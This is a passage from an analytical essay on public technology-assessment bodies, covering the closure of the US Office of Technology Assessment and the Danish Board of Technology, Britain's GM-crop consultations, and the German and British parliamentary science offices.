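The political scientist Bruce Bimber argues in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that whether experts who work closely with politicians take sides depends on the structure of the institution they serve. A president is a single client with a programme to promote, so experts who support it tend to keep their influence. Power in Congress is divided between parties, chambers and committees, and an expert who pleases one faction makes an enemy of another that may control next year's budget. Neutrality was therefore in OTA's own interest, and Bimber calls it a strategy.

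OTA's first two decades fit Bimber's argument well. The office was in most danger in 1977, when Kennedy seemed to control it, and it recovered under directors who ended the patronage and courted committees of both parties. It also survived the 1984 dispute while Republicans held the Senate and the White House. If Bimber is right, a panel that reports to a single minister has less reason to stay neutral than OTA had, even if its members are equally honest.

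Congress abolished OTA in 1995 even though the agency was still offering policy options and still had supporters in both parties. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one", Gibbons told the New York Times (Leary, 1995, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*). Kunkle argues that the more OTA avoided controversy and supplied information on request, the more it resembled the Congressional Research Service, which already answered members' questions. Kunkle also argues that bolder positions would have given the new Republican majority a political reason to close OTA.

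Other congressional agencies that claimed to be neutral survived. Between 1994 and 1996 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes, lost about 20% of its staff, and the Congressional Research Service lost about 13%. Neutrality alone therefore cannot explain why OTA was closed. Bimber's explanation, quoted by Cato Unbound, is that OTA's contribution was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies". Congress could pass a law without hearing from OTA, and usually did. Bimber's theory explains OTA's behaviour better than it predicts whether that behaviour would save the agency.

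### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won both houses of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut congressional spending. *On the Edge* (1995), a bulletin from the American Institute of Physics, reported that Republican leaders wanted to cut $200 million from the legislative branch's $2.4 billion budget. Abolishing OTA would save about $22 million, or 11% of the target. The office closed on 29 September 1995.

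OTA's opponents argued most prominently that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the California Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, said that the GAO and the Congressional Research Service could do the same work, although he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". But the GAO mainly audited programmes already running, and the Research Service worked in days or weeks. Houghton proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts into the Research Service. The House agreed to transfer OTA's functions, but Senate appropriators warned that a merger would substantially harm the Research Service, and the Librarian of Congress, who oversaw it, fought the plan. This resistance suggests that the two bodies did different jobs, though the librarian may also have been protecting his budget.

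The criticism that OTA was slow had more merit. Assessments commonly took 18 months to two years, and Robert Walker, the Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, said that too many arrived after Congress had already decided. OTA's last director, Roger Herdman, accepted that some reports came late, but pointed out that the staff gave evidence and interim findings on request. Many subjects could also wait. Julie Gorte, a former staff member, said that OTA mostly dealt with slow-moving problems, which she compared to termites in the basement, rather than urgent ones, which she compared to a wolf at the door. This defence may be weaker for frontier AI, since a two-year study might describe models that companies had already replaced. Slowness is still an unconvincing reason for closing OTA, because opponents proposed the National Academies as a substitute, and their studies took about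 18 months on average and sometimes longer.

It is hard to judge how much perceived bias contributed to OTA's closure, because few Republicans publicly gave it as their reason. The New Atlantis reports that many leading members and their staff thought OTA too liberal and still resented the missile-defence studies. A Washington Monthly article attributes the closure to a political grudge. Yet some of OTA's strongest defenders in 1995 were Republicans. Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, who had warned in 1984 that highly partisan subjects could destroy the office, spoke up to save it. Charles Grassley of Iowa told the Senate that one OTA study of a computer purchase had saved the government $368 million. Some Democrats supported abolition, including Harry Reid of Nevada, who called OTA a luxury.

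Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, consider the symbolic saving far more important than the resentment. Before making deeper cuts elsewhere, Republican leaders wanted to show that Congress would sacrifice one of its own agencies. Their best evidence is David Mason's testimony at a hearing in April 1995 for the Heritage Foundation, the think tank that had published Warner's attack eleven years earlier. Mason said that OTA did "good work and useful work" and could be a model for other agencies. He still wanted it abolished because the sacrifice would give Congress the moral authority to cut other parts of government. Some who repeated this argument may have had older grievances they preferred not to mention, but it also persuaded people who had none.

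The demand for a symbolic cut, combined with a shortage of committed users, seems the most convincing explanation for why Congress sacrificed OTA and not some other agency. OTA was small, and few members relied on it. Only committee chairs and the board could normally request a full assessment, so most members had no direct connection with the office, and many of the large class of newcomers barely knew it existed. The committees that did use it were losing staff and had their own jobs to defend. House committee staff fell from 1,947 in 1994 to 1,306 in 1996. Suspicions of bias probably made some Republicans less willing to help OTA, and members could cite duplication and slowness as respectable reasons to vote for closure.

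### What came after

Congress defunded OTA but never repealed the 1972 act that created it. In principle, Congress could revive the office by funding it and appointing a new board, which would then choose a director.

The substitutes that members had suggested took on only part of OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress asked the National Academies for 59 studies in 1997 and 1998, up from the usual 22 or so, but the number had returned to normal by 2001 and 2002. In 2001 Congress told the GAO (renamed the Government Accountability Office in 2004) to spend up to $500,000 on a trial assessment. The resulting report, on using fingerprints and other biometrics at the border, appeared in November 2002. By April 2020 the GAO had published 16 technology assessments, two of them on AI. That was less than one a year, compared with at least 20 reports a year from OTA in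 its maturity. The GAO created a larger science and technology team in 2019, with plans to grow from 49 people to as many as 140, but its technology assessments still rested on instructions in spending reports and had no statute of their own.

Attempts to revive OTA began in 2001 with a bill from Holt that attracted 87 co-sponsors but did not pass. He tried again in 2003, and from 2011 he and others repeatedly proposed a token $2.5 million to restart the office. The House rejected one such amendment in 2016 by 223 votes to 179. In 2019 it approved $6 million, but the final spending law for 2020 left the money out. Congress had asked the National Academy of Public Administration to study its need for scientific advice, but the academy's 2019 report did not evaluate a revival. Michael McCord, a member of the academy's panel, explained that he doubted support for a new office would last because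 Congress had chosen for 25 years not to bring OTA back.

In September 2019, Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a House bill to restore the office and change its design. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a nearly identical bill in the Senate. Any member of Congress could have requested a study, and staff could have given quick briefings without waiting for the board. Both changes would have given ordinary members more reason to defend the office. By April 2020, neither bill had left committee.

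## The Danish Board of Technology and its consensus conferences

Richard Sclove wanted OTA to follow the Danish practice of holding consensus conferences, public events at which a panel of lay citizens questions experts on a technology and writes a joint report. The Danish Board of Technology adapted the idea from American medical conferences, where panels of doctors and scientists judged new treatments, by replacing the experts on the panel with lay citizens. By about 2001 the board had held some 20 conferences. *Nations at ease with radical knowledge* (Horst and Irwin, 2010) cites a list of 18 countries that had used the method. Even so, in 2011 all the parties in the Danish parliament agreed to end the board's grant.

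### A board without politicians

The Danish parliament, the Folketing, set up the first version of the board in 1986 as a temporary body, during public controversy over biotechnology and computers. An act of 14 June 1995 replaced it with a permanent, self-governing institution. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that later abolished the board, reproduces the terms of that act in full.

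The Danish act barred members of parliament from being governors, whereas members of Congress had filled every voting seat on OTA's board. The research minister appointed all eleven governors but could freely choose only four, including the chair. Outside bodies, including the trade unions, the employers' confederation, the local authorities and the research councils, nominated the other seven. Employers were therefore represented on the board but could not control it. A separate assembly of up to 50 representatives, mostly from similar organisations, met twice a year to suggest and discuss projects but had no vote on them.

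The governors decided what to study, and could turn down topics proposed by Parliament or the government. The board chose its own methods, though the act required it to favour those that brought individual members of the public directly into the assessment. It had no legal right to information from companies, but this mattered less because the board didn't test technologies itself.

Parliament controlled the board's funding through an annual vote. The grant was DKK 10.5 million (about €1.4 million) in 2011. According to Teknologirådet's *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011), the board's written objection to its abolition, this was about the same in nominal terms as in 1995, mainly because of a large cut in 2001. After 16 years of inflation, the grant was therefore worth less. The minister also supervised the board and could inspect its books and activities at any time.

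### From topic to report

The governors had the first and broadest say over framing. Every year the staff asked members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens for ideas, and for 2002 they received 172. According to Participedia's *The Danish Board of Technology Foundation* (2010), an account written in 2001 with the help of an interview with one of the board's project managers, the governors picked about 20 ideas, the staff wrote two pages on each, and the governors chose six or seven projects. The governors then approved a detailed plan for each project, including its method. Only one or two projects a year became consensus conferences, and the rest used methods such as expert working groups or workshops.

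For a conference, the staff assembled a small planning group of people with different kinds of knowledge about the subject. The group set the limits of the topic, checked the introductory material and helped list possible experts. Outsiders rarely noticed this work, but it could shape the result as much as anything said on stage. If nobody in a planning group on the Heron model had thought about older waterworks, the lay panel probably wouldn't have either, unless a panel member happened to work at one.

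The staff also recruited the panel, first through newspaper advertisements and, for later conferences, by writing to a random sample of adults. Interested people sent in a letter about themselves, and the staff chose around 15 with a mix of ages, jobs, education and home regions. They did not try to balance the panel by political party. Fifteen volunteers can't represent a country statistically, and people willing to spend several weekends discussing gene technology are probably more curious about it than most people.

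The panel met for two preparatory weekends with a facilitator. Its members read the material, heard introductory talks and wrote the questions that the experts would have to answer at the conference, which gave the citizens real power over the framing. The panel also had a say in which experts to invite and could ask for a kind of expertise missing from the list. But the planning group had drawn up that list, and lay people cannot easily ask for a critic they have never heard of.

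The conference lasted four days and was open to the public. The experts answered the questions on the first day, and the panel cross-examined them on the second, when the audience could also join in. A company could send someone to speak or argue from the floor, but it had no part in drafting the panel's report. The panel withdrew to write the report and read it aloud on the last day. Experts could then correct factual errors but not change the panel's opinions. The board said that its staff created the process but left the results to the participants.

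The search for consensus also affected the panel's report. A panel under pressure to agree may soften or drop whatever divides it, and a member who holds out can win concessions. Horst and Irwin quote the critics Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, who ask why agreement should be more useful to policymakers than an account of where people disagree. The report went to the press and to parliament, which had no duty to answer it.

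### Blood tests for job applicants

The clearest example of a conference that affected the law concerns medical tests for job applicants. According to Participedia, a lay panel argued that employers should never require applicants to have a blood test. Parliament debated the issue and banned the requirement in 1992, partly because of the conference. This was probably the board's 1989 conference on mapping human genes, where one of the panel's main concerns was the use of genetic tests by employers and insurers. If so, the panel considered how a subject that researchers usually presented in medical terms could affect people looking for work.

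The example has weaknesses. Participedia relied partly on the board's own staff and doesn't say how much the panel influenced the decision. Trade unions had their own reasons to oppose such tests. The date is also doubtful, or at least incomplete, since Denmark's main statute on employers' use of health information is from 1996.

Successes like this seem to have been rare. Horst and Irwin found it very hard to name recommendations from consensus conferences that had passed directly into policy, although the British sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote in 2007 that the conferences' findings entered Danish parliamentary debate "as a matter of routine". A European study reported by Participedia found that 75% of members of parliament knew about the conferences, and about half of those had attended one. But only 13% of those who knew the method thought it sometimes led to debates, laws or other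 initiatives in parliament. Part of the trouble was timing, since a report might reach members years before they considered an issue or a few months after they had settled it.

A panel can also influence decisions slowly, through newspapers or by changing what politicians think voters will accept, and neither the survey nor a search of statutes would pick up much of that. Horst and Irwin argue against judging the conferences only by their effect on policy. They trace the conferences to a Danish ideal associated with the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig, who thought that ordinary people understood the common good better than the learned did. On this view, the conferences were valuable as a public expression of how Danes believed they ought to make decisions, which may be true but is hard to defend in a budget negotiation.

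### The closure

Politicians could also turn the ideal against the board. In his New Year's speech of 2002, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the new right-wing prime minister, attacked a "tyranny of experts" and promised to close many advisory committees. The list of committees to close came three weeks later and originally included the Board of Technology, even though the board existed partly to give lay people a hearing. The board survived with less money. By 2010 it had not held a consensus conference since 2005, when it held one as part of a European project with outside funding, and it had no plans for another.

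On 15 November 2011, under a centre-left government, all the parties agreed to add DKK 300 million to a research reserve for 2012 and to pay for this partly by ending the board's grant. The law abolishing the board came later, although it is sometimes dated to November 2011. The minister, Morten Østergaard, introduced the bill on 1 February 2012. The act, published in the official gazette Lovtidende as *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), is dated 18 June and took effect on 20 June.

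Nobody seems to have justified the closure by accusing the board of bias. In Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the parliamentary committee on research praised the board's independence and impartiality but recommended passing the bill unchanged. Østergaard (2012), introducing the bill in *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, said it was meant not only to save money but also to open up the field the board had occupied.

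The board replied that closing it would save less than it appeared to, because Denmark would lose income such as the DKK 13 million in European Union contracts the board had signed in 2011. It had asked for an international evaluation in 2010 and again in 2011, and it admitted that an evaluation would probably call for changes. Its own 2011 review had already found that it needed to be more visible and do more work aimed at the press. The board proposed using 2012 for the evaluation, but parliament went ahead with the closure.

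### Who would have defended it?

The board's own explanation, in its entry in EPTA's comparative table, is that Danish politics had split into left and right blocs over the previous ten years, and that the blocs talked to each other less and so had less use for an independent assessment. As its main evidence, the board cites a marked fall over five years in parliament's requests for hearings, which were public sessions with experts that the board organised for committees.

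All the parties signed the deal, from the far left to the free-market Liberal Alliance, so neither bloc forced the closure on the other. This is compatible with the board's theory, since two blocs that have each stopped listening can easily agree to save money by cutting a neutral adviser. But much of the board's distance from parliament was older than the decade of bloc politics, which the theory doesn't explain. Participedia's account from 2001 already describes members who rarely came to meetings about the board's results, seldom asked for a project and needed reminding that the board existed. Members were using hearings more and more in 2001, however, so the later fall in their use does look like a real change.

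In *On the weakness of strong ties*, Maja Horst (2014) suggests that the board's success as an institution is why ordinary Danes did not actively support it. One possible explanation is that a public office with a statute and a budget seems secure, so citizens may think well of it without feeling responsible for its survival. A campaign group, by contrast, has members who notice when it is in trouble.

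The protests that did come fit this fairly well, since they were mostly from colleagues and partners, few of whom had votes that a Danish politician needed. In an open letter from EPTA (2011), the directors of Europe's technology assessment offices told members of parliament that they were "very surprised". The board's director, Klüver (2011), pointed supporters to a critical editorial in the journal *Nature*. The Swedish science engagement group Vetenskap & Allmänhet appealed for messages of support in *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011). In Denmark, one objection came from the national association for adult education, Dansk Folkeoplysnings Samråd, in *Udkast til lovforslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2011), but the association had the right to nominate one of the board's governors.

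A simpler explanation for the public's absence, though, is that most Danes may never have had any connection with the board to lose. Twenty conferences with about 15 panellists each involved some 300 people, in a country of more than five million. Testing Horst's idea properly would require comparing the board with a similar but less well-established body, to see whether that body's public fought harder for it.

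The two accounts can both be right. Bloc politics helps explain why parliament had less use for the board, and Horst's idea helps explain why closing it did politicians so little harm. Neither explains the timing, which was due to the search for research money. OTA had closed in similar circumstances, when a new majority wanted savings and few people depended on the office, though many respected it.

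### Living on commissions

The board continued as a private body. With permission from parliament's finance committee, it set up a non-profit foundation that took over its activities on 20 June 2012, the day the abolition took effect. Under Danish law, a foundation of this type earns its income commercially and spends it on a public purpose. The research committee welcomed the arrangement but said it must not oblige parliament to provide any particular resources.

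The board had been building up outside income since 2001, and its European contracts in 2011 were worth more than its grant, although such contracts often run for several years. It lost the grant, which it could spend as it liked. In its objection to the bill, the board said the grant had let its governors start work free from the influence of interested parties, and it asked parliament to focus on whether to preserve that ability.

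| Decision | Public board, 1995–2012 | Foundation, from 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The governors chose from open suggestions | A client proposes it, or staff and partners find a topic and then a funder |
| Assessors | Staff recruited the planning groups and lay panels | Staff run the projects, under arm's-length rules |
| Money | A yearly grant, plus outside contracts | Clients and funders, project by project |
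| Access | No legal right to companies' information | No legal right to companies' information |
| Text | At a consensus conference, the lay panel wrote it | Arm's-length rules are meant to protect it from clients |
| Continuation | Parliament could end the grant or repeal the act | The foundation must keep winning work |

According to EPTA, the foundation promised clear rules to keep projects "at arm's length" from whoever paid for them, and said it could put some lines of business into separate companies. Such rules can stop a client from rewriting a lay panel's report, but they don't fund reports that no client wants to buy. The British survey of commissioned academics found the strongest link between departments and favourable results at the question-setting stage, which arm's-length rules protect least. A foundation with many clients can better afford to refuse a badly framed commission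 than one with a single client. But if no ministry, company or charity will pay to ask whether a technology is needed at all, the question may go unasked.

At the start the foundation expected a turnover of about DKK 9 million a year, less than the old grant alone. Its money had come mainly from municipalities, regions, government agencies, the European Commission and the European Parliament, and it hoped to add charities and the Danish parliament. It has since grown. It merged with a smaller participation organisation, DeltagerDanmark, in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024, as EPTA's *Denmark* records. Civic Tech Field Guide's *DEMOCRACY X* lists about 50 specialists, compared with a staff of about 12 in 2001, so clients have been willing to pay for the method. The formal tie to parliament has loosened, and since 2017 the organisation has been an associate rather than a full member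 of the European network.

Its recent work on AI shows that a commission can settle important questions before citizens are consulted. From February to December 2026, Democracy X is running "citizen labs" on an AI assistant for Denmark's digital public services, according to EPTA's *Citizen labs for a an AI based digital assistant*. It is working with CAISA, a cluster of Danish universities, and the labs are part of the state's digital taskforce for AI. The organisers want to know citizens' hopes and fears about the assistant, and which values should guide its development. EPTA's notice does not identify the funder or who wrote the questions. It says the assistant "will be embedded" in public services, which suggests that the state had already decided to have one. Participants can influence how the assistant behaves, but a panel at one of the old conferences could have started by asking whether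 Denmark needed it.

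## British public deliberations on genetically modified crops

In 1994 Britain tried the Danish consensus conference on the subject of genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, for example so that the plants survive a weedkiller. In 2003 the British government paid for a much bigger, nationwide debate on GM crops, called "GM Nation?". Critics of such exercises make three complaints, often without separating them: the sponsor had an interest in the answer, the question was too narrow, and the government ignored the result. Each complaint needs its own remedy, since a neutral funder, for instance, can't make a minister act on a report.

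### The conference of 1994

In November 1994, sixteen volunteers, including a road sweeper and an airline pilot, met at Regent's College in London to question experts about plant biotechnology, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, had commissioned the Science Museum to hold a conference on that topic, so the sponsor had set the subject before anyone recruited the panel. Few people outside the field were arguing about GM plants yet, and no government decision depended on the panel's answer. The Open University's *Consensus conference on plant biotechnology* attributes the timing more to interest in the method than to any pressing need for advice.

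More than 400 people answered advertisements in regional newspapers. According to the Open University's account, a steering committee selected the 16 panel members, but The Independent reported in October 1994 that the organisers chose them at random. Both could be true if the committee drew names at random within groups defined by characteristics such as age and education. The committee would have had more influence over the panel if it had hand-picked the members.

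The panel's first briefing, in September, came from industry and from academic groups working on plant genetic engineering. The panel then wrote seven questions and named the experts it wanted to answer them. It debated the questions with the experts over three days in front of the public and the media, according to Times Higher Education.

The panel's report gave short answers to its questions, which covered topics including the effects on consumers, the moral problems and the prospects for effective regulation. It made several recommendations, none of them particularly new. The Open University blames the method for this, since a panel that has to agree will probably leave out anything radical. The report went to politicians, scientists, companies and journalists, and had a negligible effect on policy.

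### The government's terms in 2003

By 1999 GM food had become a national controversy. Supermarkets were withdrawing products, two tabloid newspapers were campaigning against the technology, and the Prince of Wales had published ten sceptical questions about it. The government responded by setting up the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, an advisory body that included critics of GM crops. In 2001 the commission called for a broad public debate on whether farmers should grow GM crops commercially. Government field trials were already measuring how the weedkillers used with some of these crops affected farmland wildlife.

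*Between Policy and Politics* (Joss, 2005) compares the debate the commission requested with the one the government approved. The commission wanted £1 million, enough time, freedom for the public to frame the issues, and a debate that could draw on the results of the field trials. In summer 2002 the government agreed to a debate but offered £250,000. It required the debate to finish before the trial results came out in autumn 2003, and it put its own publicity agency, the Central Office of Information, in charge of the events. It also ordered separate reviews of the science, under its chief scientific adviser, and of costs and benefits, by the prime minister's Strategy Unit.

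A steering board oversaw the debate at arm's length from ministers. The government appointed the commission's chairman, Malcolm Grant, to lead the board. Six other commission members joined him, along with the director of a group campaigning for a five-year freeze on GM crops, the chairman of a biotechnology industry association and an official from parliament's science office. With this membership, neither side could easily claim that the other controlled the board.

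Hagan reported in *Public debate or PR stunt?* that eleven advisers had called the budget "derisory" and warned that the debate might look like a public relations exercise. Grant made similar complaints on the radio and in the newspapers in February 2003. The government then doubled the budget to £500,000 and extended the deadline to July, still before the trial results.

The public phase lasted only six weeks, from 3 June to 18 July. The booklets and films for the meetings arrived just before it began or during it, and people who organised local events got no money, even for a speaker's travel. The participation figures in the table come from *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005), written by the official evaluators.

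| Part of the debate | Who could take part | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary workshops, November 2002 | Recruited members of the public; one workshop for people active on the issue | 9 workshops of 16–20 people |
| Main public meetings | Anyone | 6 meetings, about 1,000 people |
| Meetings hosted by councils and other large organisations | Anyone | About 40 meetings |
| Local meetings | Anyone | More than 600 meetings |
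| Feedback forms, on paper and online | Anyone | 36,553 forms |
| Closed discussion groups | Recruited members of the public | 10 groups, 77 people |

The organisers estimated that 20,000 people attended the open meetings. Joss cautions that some people may have filled in the online form more than once.

### Who took part, and what they said

The board published its report on 24 September 2003. Its main findings were that people were generally uneasy about GM, that their attitudes hardened as they became more involved in the subject, and that there was little support for growing the crops commercially soon (Times Higher Education, *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study*, 2003). Just over half of those in the open debate wanted no GM crops in Britain under any circumstances (Open University, *The GM Nation? debate*). Many also distrusted the government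 and multinational companies.

Rowe and colleagues found that the participants were not particularly representative and tended to be more negative about GM food than the public as a whole. To check this, the evaluators had commissioned a survey from the polling company MORI straight after the debate. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) reported that 36% of respondents opposed GM food. About half of the participants wanted a total ban on the crops, which is, if anything, a stronger position than opposing the food, so the gap between the two figures probably understates how much more hostile the participants were.

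An industry group went further, saying that cluster analysis identified nearly 80% of the forms as "orchestrated by campaigning groups", according to a press report reposted on the campaign website GMWatch as *Britain delivers overwhelming verdict*. Grant rejected the charge. Cluster analysis groups forms with similar answers, but it can't show whether people answered alike because a campaign had coached them or because they agreed. Joss attended meetings in Glasgow and the Sussex village of Forest Row, and met students, farmers, mothers and pensioners as well as campaigners. Joss thought it patronising to invite the public to a debate and then be surprised when interested people came.

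The closed groups are better evidence of what less committed people thought, because they excluded anyone already deeply involved in the issue. They met twice, two weeks apart, and members read about GM crops and kept diaries in between. By the second meeting, members were more convinced that the technology could bring medical benefits, but also more worried about its risks. They wanted to delay GM crops, not ban them. The groups had seventy-seven members, too few to measure national opinion. Their answers support the board's finding that there was little desire for an early start, but not the outright rejection on many of the forms.

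Levidow (2009), in *Democratizing Agri-Biotechnology?*, argues that screening out activists to find the "real" public treats people as representative only if they have not yet taken an interest. His objection carries some weight, because by 2003 many ordinary organisations had been discussing GM food for years. But a government that wants to know how common a view is still has to ask people who wouldn't have come to a meeting.

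The evaluators had no financial stake in pleasing the sponsor, because the debate had no budget for an evaluation and they worked unpaid. But they joined late, and the first workshop took place before they received the board's final list of objectives.

### The sponsor's interest

In 1994 the research council had an obvious interest, since it funded the kind of research under discussion, and it also chose the subject. The early briefing from companies and laboratories could also have given the panel a favourable first impression of the technology. But the panel wrote the report itself, and the need to agree could explain the report's mildness just as well. At the October weekend the members were already planning to ask why anyone needed the technology, which a panel under the sponsor's control would be unlikely to ask.

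John Durant of the Science Museum defended the exercise in advance in *Taking tomatoes seriously*. He presents the research council's commission as a sign that scientists increasingly saw the need for dialogue with the public, and points to the Danish parliament's debate on genetic information after the 1989 conference. His account of the motive is reasonable, but he was an organiser. Marris and Joly (1999), in *Between Consensus and Citizens*, note that people closely involved in running or promoting consensus conferences wrote most of the analyses of them, and concentrated on practical matters. One of their examples is a 1995 book, published by the Science Museum, that Durant edited with Simon Joss, who later criticised "GM Nation?".

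When the British government sponsored the 2003 debate, it was publicly known to be well disposed to GM crops. Horst and Irwin recall that in a speech the year before, Tony Blair had contrasted an evidence-based approach to new opportunities with "a path of timidity in the face of the unknown". Yet the debate's report must have been unwelcome to the government, so the sponsor's interest clearly didn't decide the findings.

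The government's role may have affected the debate's budget and timetable. Michael Meacher, environment minister until 2003, told the Open University that the government had been "cheese-paring" because it didn't want too many people in the debate. Meacher knew the department from the inside, but he had also become a critic of how it ran the exercise. An unnamed source close to the organisers told Joss that the department asked to meet members of the board almost every week. Neither account proves that ministers meant to weaken the debate. A rushed and poorly advertised debate was also a bad way to get a friendlier answer, since the people most likely to hear about it in time were those who already cared about the issue. But the limited money and time did make the result easier to dismiss.

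### The narrow question

Marris and Joly summarize several critics' case against the 1994 conference. These critics include Barns (1995), in *Manufacturing consensus?*, and Derrick Purdue, who asked who decides "what the issues are" and what counts as relevant knowledge. The critics argued that the format reinforced the division between experts, who have knowledge, and lay people, who only ask questions, so non-scientific objections lost legitimacy. Levidow, another critic, called the conference an attempt to "technologize democracy".

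The panel was free to write its own questions, including one about morality, which weakens the broadest version of this criticism. The critics have a stronger case that the sponsor narrowed the conference by making plant biotechnology its subject. The panel therefore started from a particular technology and asked what to do about it, whereas a panel on the future of farming could have compared that technology with other ways of controlling pests.

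In "GM Nation?", members of the public had more say over the agenda at first. They raised food, choice, trust, regulation and ethics in preliminary workshops, and the 13 questions on the feedback form came from those discussions. But the government had already divided the subject into three parts: a public debate, a science review by experts and an economic study by officials. The science and economic reviews came out in mid-July, as the meetings were ending, and the field trial results followed in October. Participants therefore lacked the main official evidence on the crops' effects when they debated whether to grow them. A ministry could put a citizens' panel on the Heron model in the same position by asking for its verdict a month before the test results.

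The materials narrowed the discussion further. The workbook set out opposing arguments but removed the names of the people who made them, so readers couldn't tell whether a claim came from a seed company or a campaign group. Levidow adds that at a Royal Society meeting for the science review, speakers could freely claim that GM crops would help to solve global problems, but the chair cut off anyone who questioned this, on the grounds that they were going beyond science. This is a critic's account of one meeting, but the difficulty it describes is real, because somebody has to decide which claims count as science and that decision can favour one side.

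In the village hall at Forest Row, the audience kept comparing the government's assurances about GM crops with its claims about weapons in Iraq. The chair at first tried to bring them back to GM crops, but many of them thought the subject was whether they could trust the government.

### The unused result

The 1994 report had no effect, though it is slightly unfair to say it was ignored, because no policymaker had requested it and nobody had promised to act on it. The Open University concludes that organisers need a political commitment to take the panel seriously and a subject on which a decision is due. It credits Britain's second consensus conference, on radioactive waste in 1999, with learning from the first and having much more influence.

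The complaint is stronger against "GM Nation?", because the government had sponsored it ahead of a decision and had promised "to take public opinion into account as far as possible". In early 2004 the government announced that it would allow commercial GM crops case by case. In its formal reply to the board in March, it promised proper labelling, measures to stop GM crops contaminating other crops, and open information, and said it would consider GM-free zones. Shortly before, The Guardian had published leaked papers in which the environment secretary and her officials discussed how to "wear public opposition down" with scientific argument.

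Rowe and colleagues judge that the debate had only minor influence, and that the government set policy according to other concerns, with no clear input from the results. Labelling and protection for other farmers do match concerns people had raised about choice and safeguards, but that doesn't show that the debate led to these measures. The government had no duty to obey a self-selected audience, since it also answered to parliament. Its clearest failure was that it never explained how it would take public views into account, as the commission had asked it to do in April 2002. It gave only a vague promise, so nobody could tell afterwards whether it had kept it.

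Biotechnology companies later gave up on growing genetically modified crops in Europe, at least for a time. In 2004 the government abolished the commission that had proposed the debate, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Select committee report on GM crops endorses Council*.

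## Parliamentary offices in Germany, Britain and Flanders

In 2000 the British Parliament made its science office permanent. That year the parliament of Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, founded an institute for technology assessment, which it closed at the end of 2012. The German office, TAB, has worked for the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 1990 and has a contract until August 2028. All three were small and tried to stay out of party politics, so those qualities alone can't explain why only the Flemish institute closed.

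### Three plans for the Bundestag

In 1973 the Christian Democrats, then in opposition, proposed an office to evaluate new technology for the Bundestag. OTA was the model in many respects. The German parties then argued about the design for 16 years. TAB's *History of TA in the German Bundestag* describes the three plans that a commission of inquiry put forward in 1989:

- The Christian Democrats and the Free Democrats, who by then governed together, wanted to give the job to the existing research committee, which would hire an outside institution to carry out the studies.
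- The Social Democrats wanted a new committee and a unit of about 15 scientists inside the Bundestag, with support from a board of trustees.
- The Greens wanted a foundation with its own institute. Members of parliament and outside experts would head it together.

The coalition used its majority to pass its own plan in November 1989. The Bundestag (2025) explains in its handbook that the coalition wanted an outside institute because it would be closer to the country's existing experts, have more administrative freedom and be less exposed to party influence. OTA had suffered from party influence in the 1970s, when members of its board placed their own aides on its staff. But the coalition's plan left political control entirely with a committee of politicians, whereas the Greens would have shared it with outsiders.

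TAB began as a coalition project, but the Social Democrats soon joined the governing parties in the motion that led the Bundestag to make the office permanent in March 1993.

### Who decides what at TAB

The Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Centre won the first contract in 1990, for a three-year trial. Its department for systems analysis, now part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), has run TAB ever since. KIT appoints the director after consulting the research committee. According to EPTA, KIT cannot instruct the director or staff on the content of their work for the Bundestag, and the director alone chooses the staff.

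TAB has much less say over its topics. Parliamentary groups and committees propose them, and TAB comments on whether each one is workable. A group of rapporteurs, with one member from each party in the Bundestag, then selects topics for the committee to approve. For the programme of 2026 and 2027, TAB received about 50 proposals. The committee approved twelve studies in June 2026, nine of them in a shorter format, and six more topics will become briefing papers.

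The rapporteurs also discuss finished reports before the committee accepts them. They decide everything by consensus, so in principle a single party could keep a topic off the list or delay a report. Reports can also be delayed when there are no rapporteurs to read them. TAB (2026) reports that after the early election of 2025, the group didn't resume its monthly meetings until September, and then had a series of finished reports to work through. A delay of several months could make a study of the latest AI models out of date, though it would matter little for a study of forests.

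Since 1993 the contracts have normally run for five years, and the committee invites competing bids for them. In 2018 the committee heard presentations from the applicants and chose KIT unanimously. It chose KIT again in 2023. A contract usually outlasts the four-year term of the Bundestag that signed it, so a new majority inherits an adviser it did not choose. The current contract began before the 2025 election and continues until 2028. KIT's partners have changed several times, but KIT and its predecessor have won every contract. Perhaps nobody else could do the work as well, or potential rivals don't think they could win. Either way, TAB has a reason to keep every party reasonably content before each renewal.

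### A British charity that Parliament took over

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) was a charity outside Parliament for its first three years. Learned societies and scientific foundations paid for it, with the intention that Parliament would eventually take over. EPTA records that both Houses took over the funding in 1992 and made the office permanent in 2000, after a Commons committee examined it and the Commons debated it. Members could therefore try the service before Parliament had to pay for it. The original funders had their own interest, since they presumably wanted politicians to listen to scientists, but they didn't represent a single industry.

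In 2017, a board of fourteen parliamentarians and four outside scientists and engineers determined everything POST did. The office employed six specialists, a director and two assistants, and usually had five or six visiting fellows. EPTA puts its direct costs at about £500,000 a year, not counting the offices, computers and training that Parliament provided.

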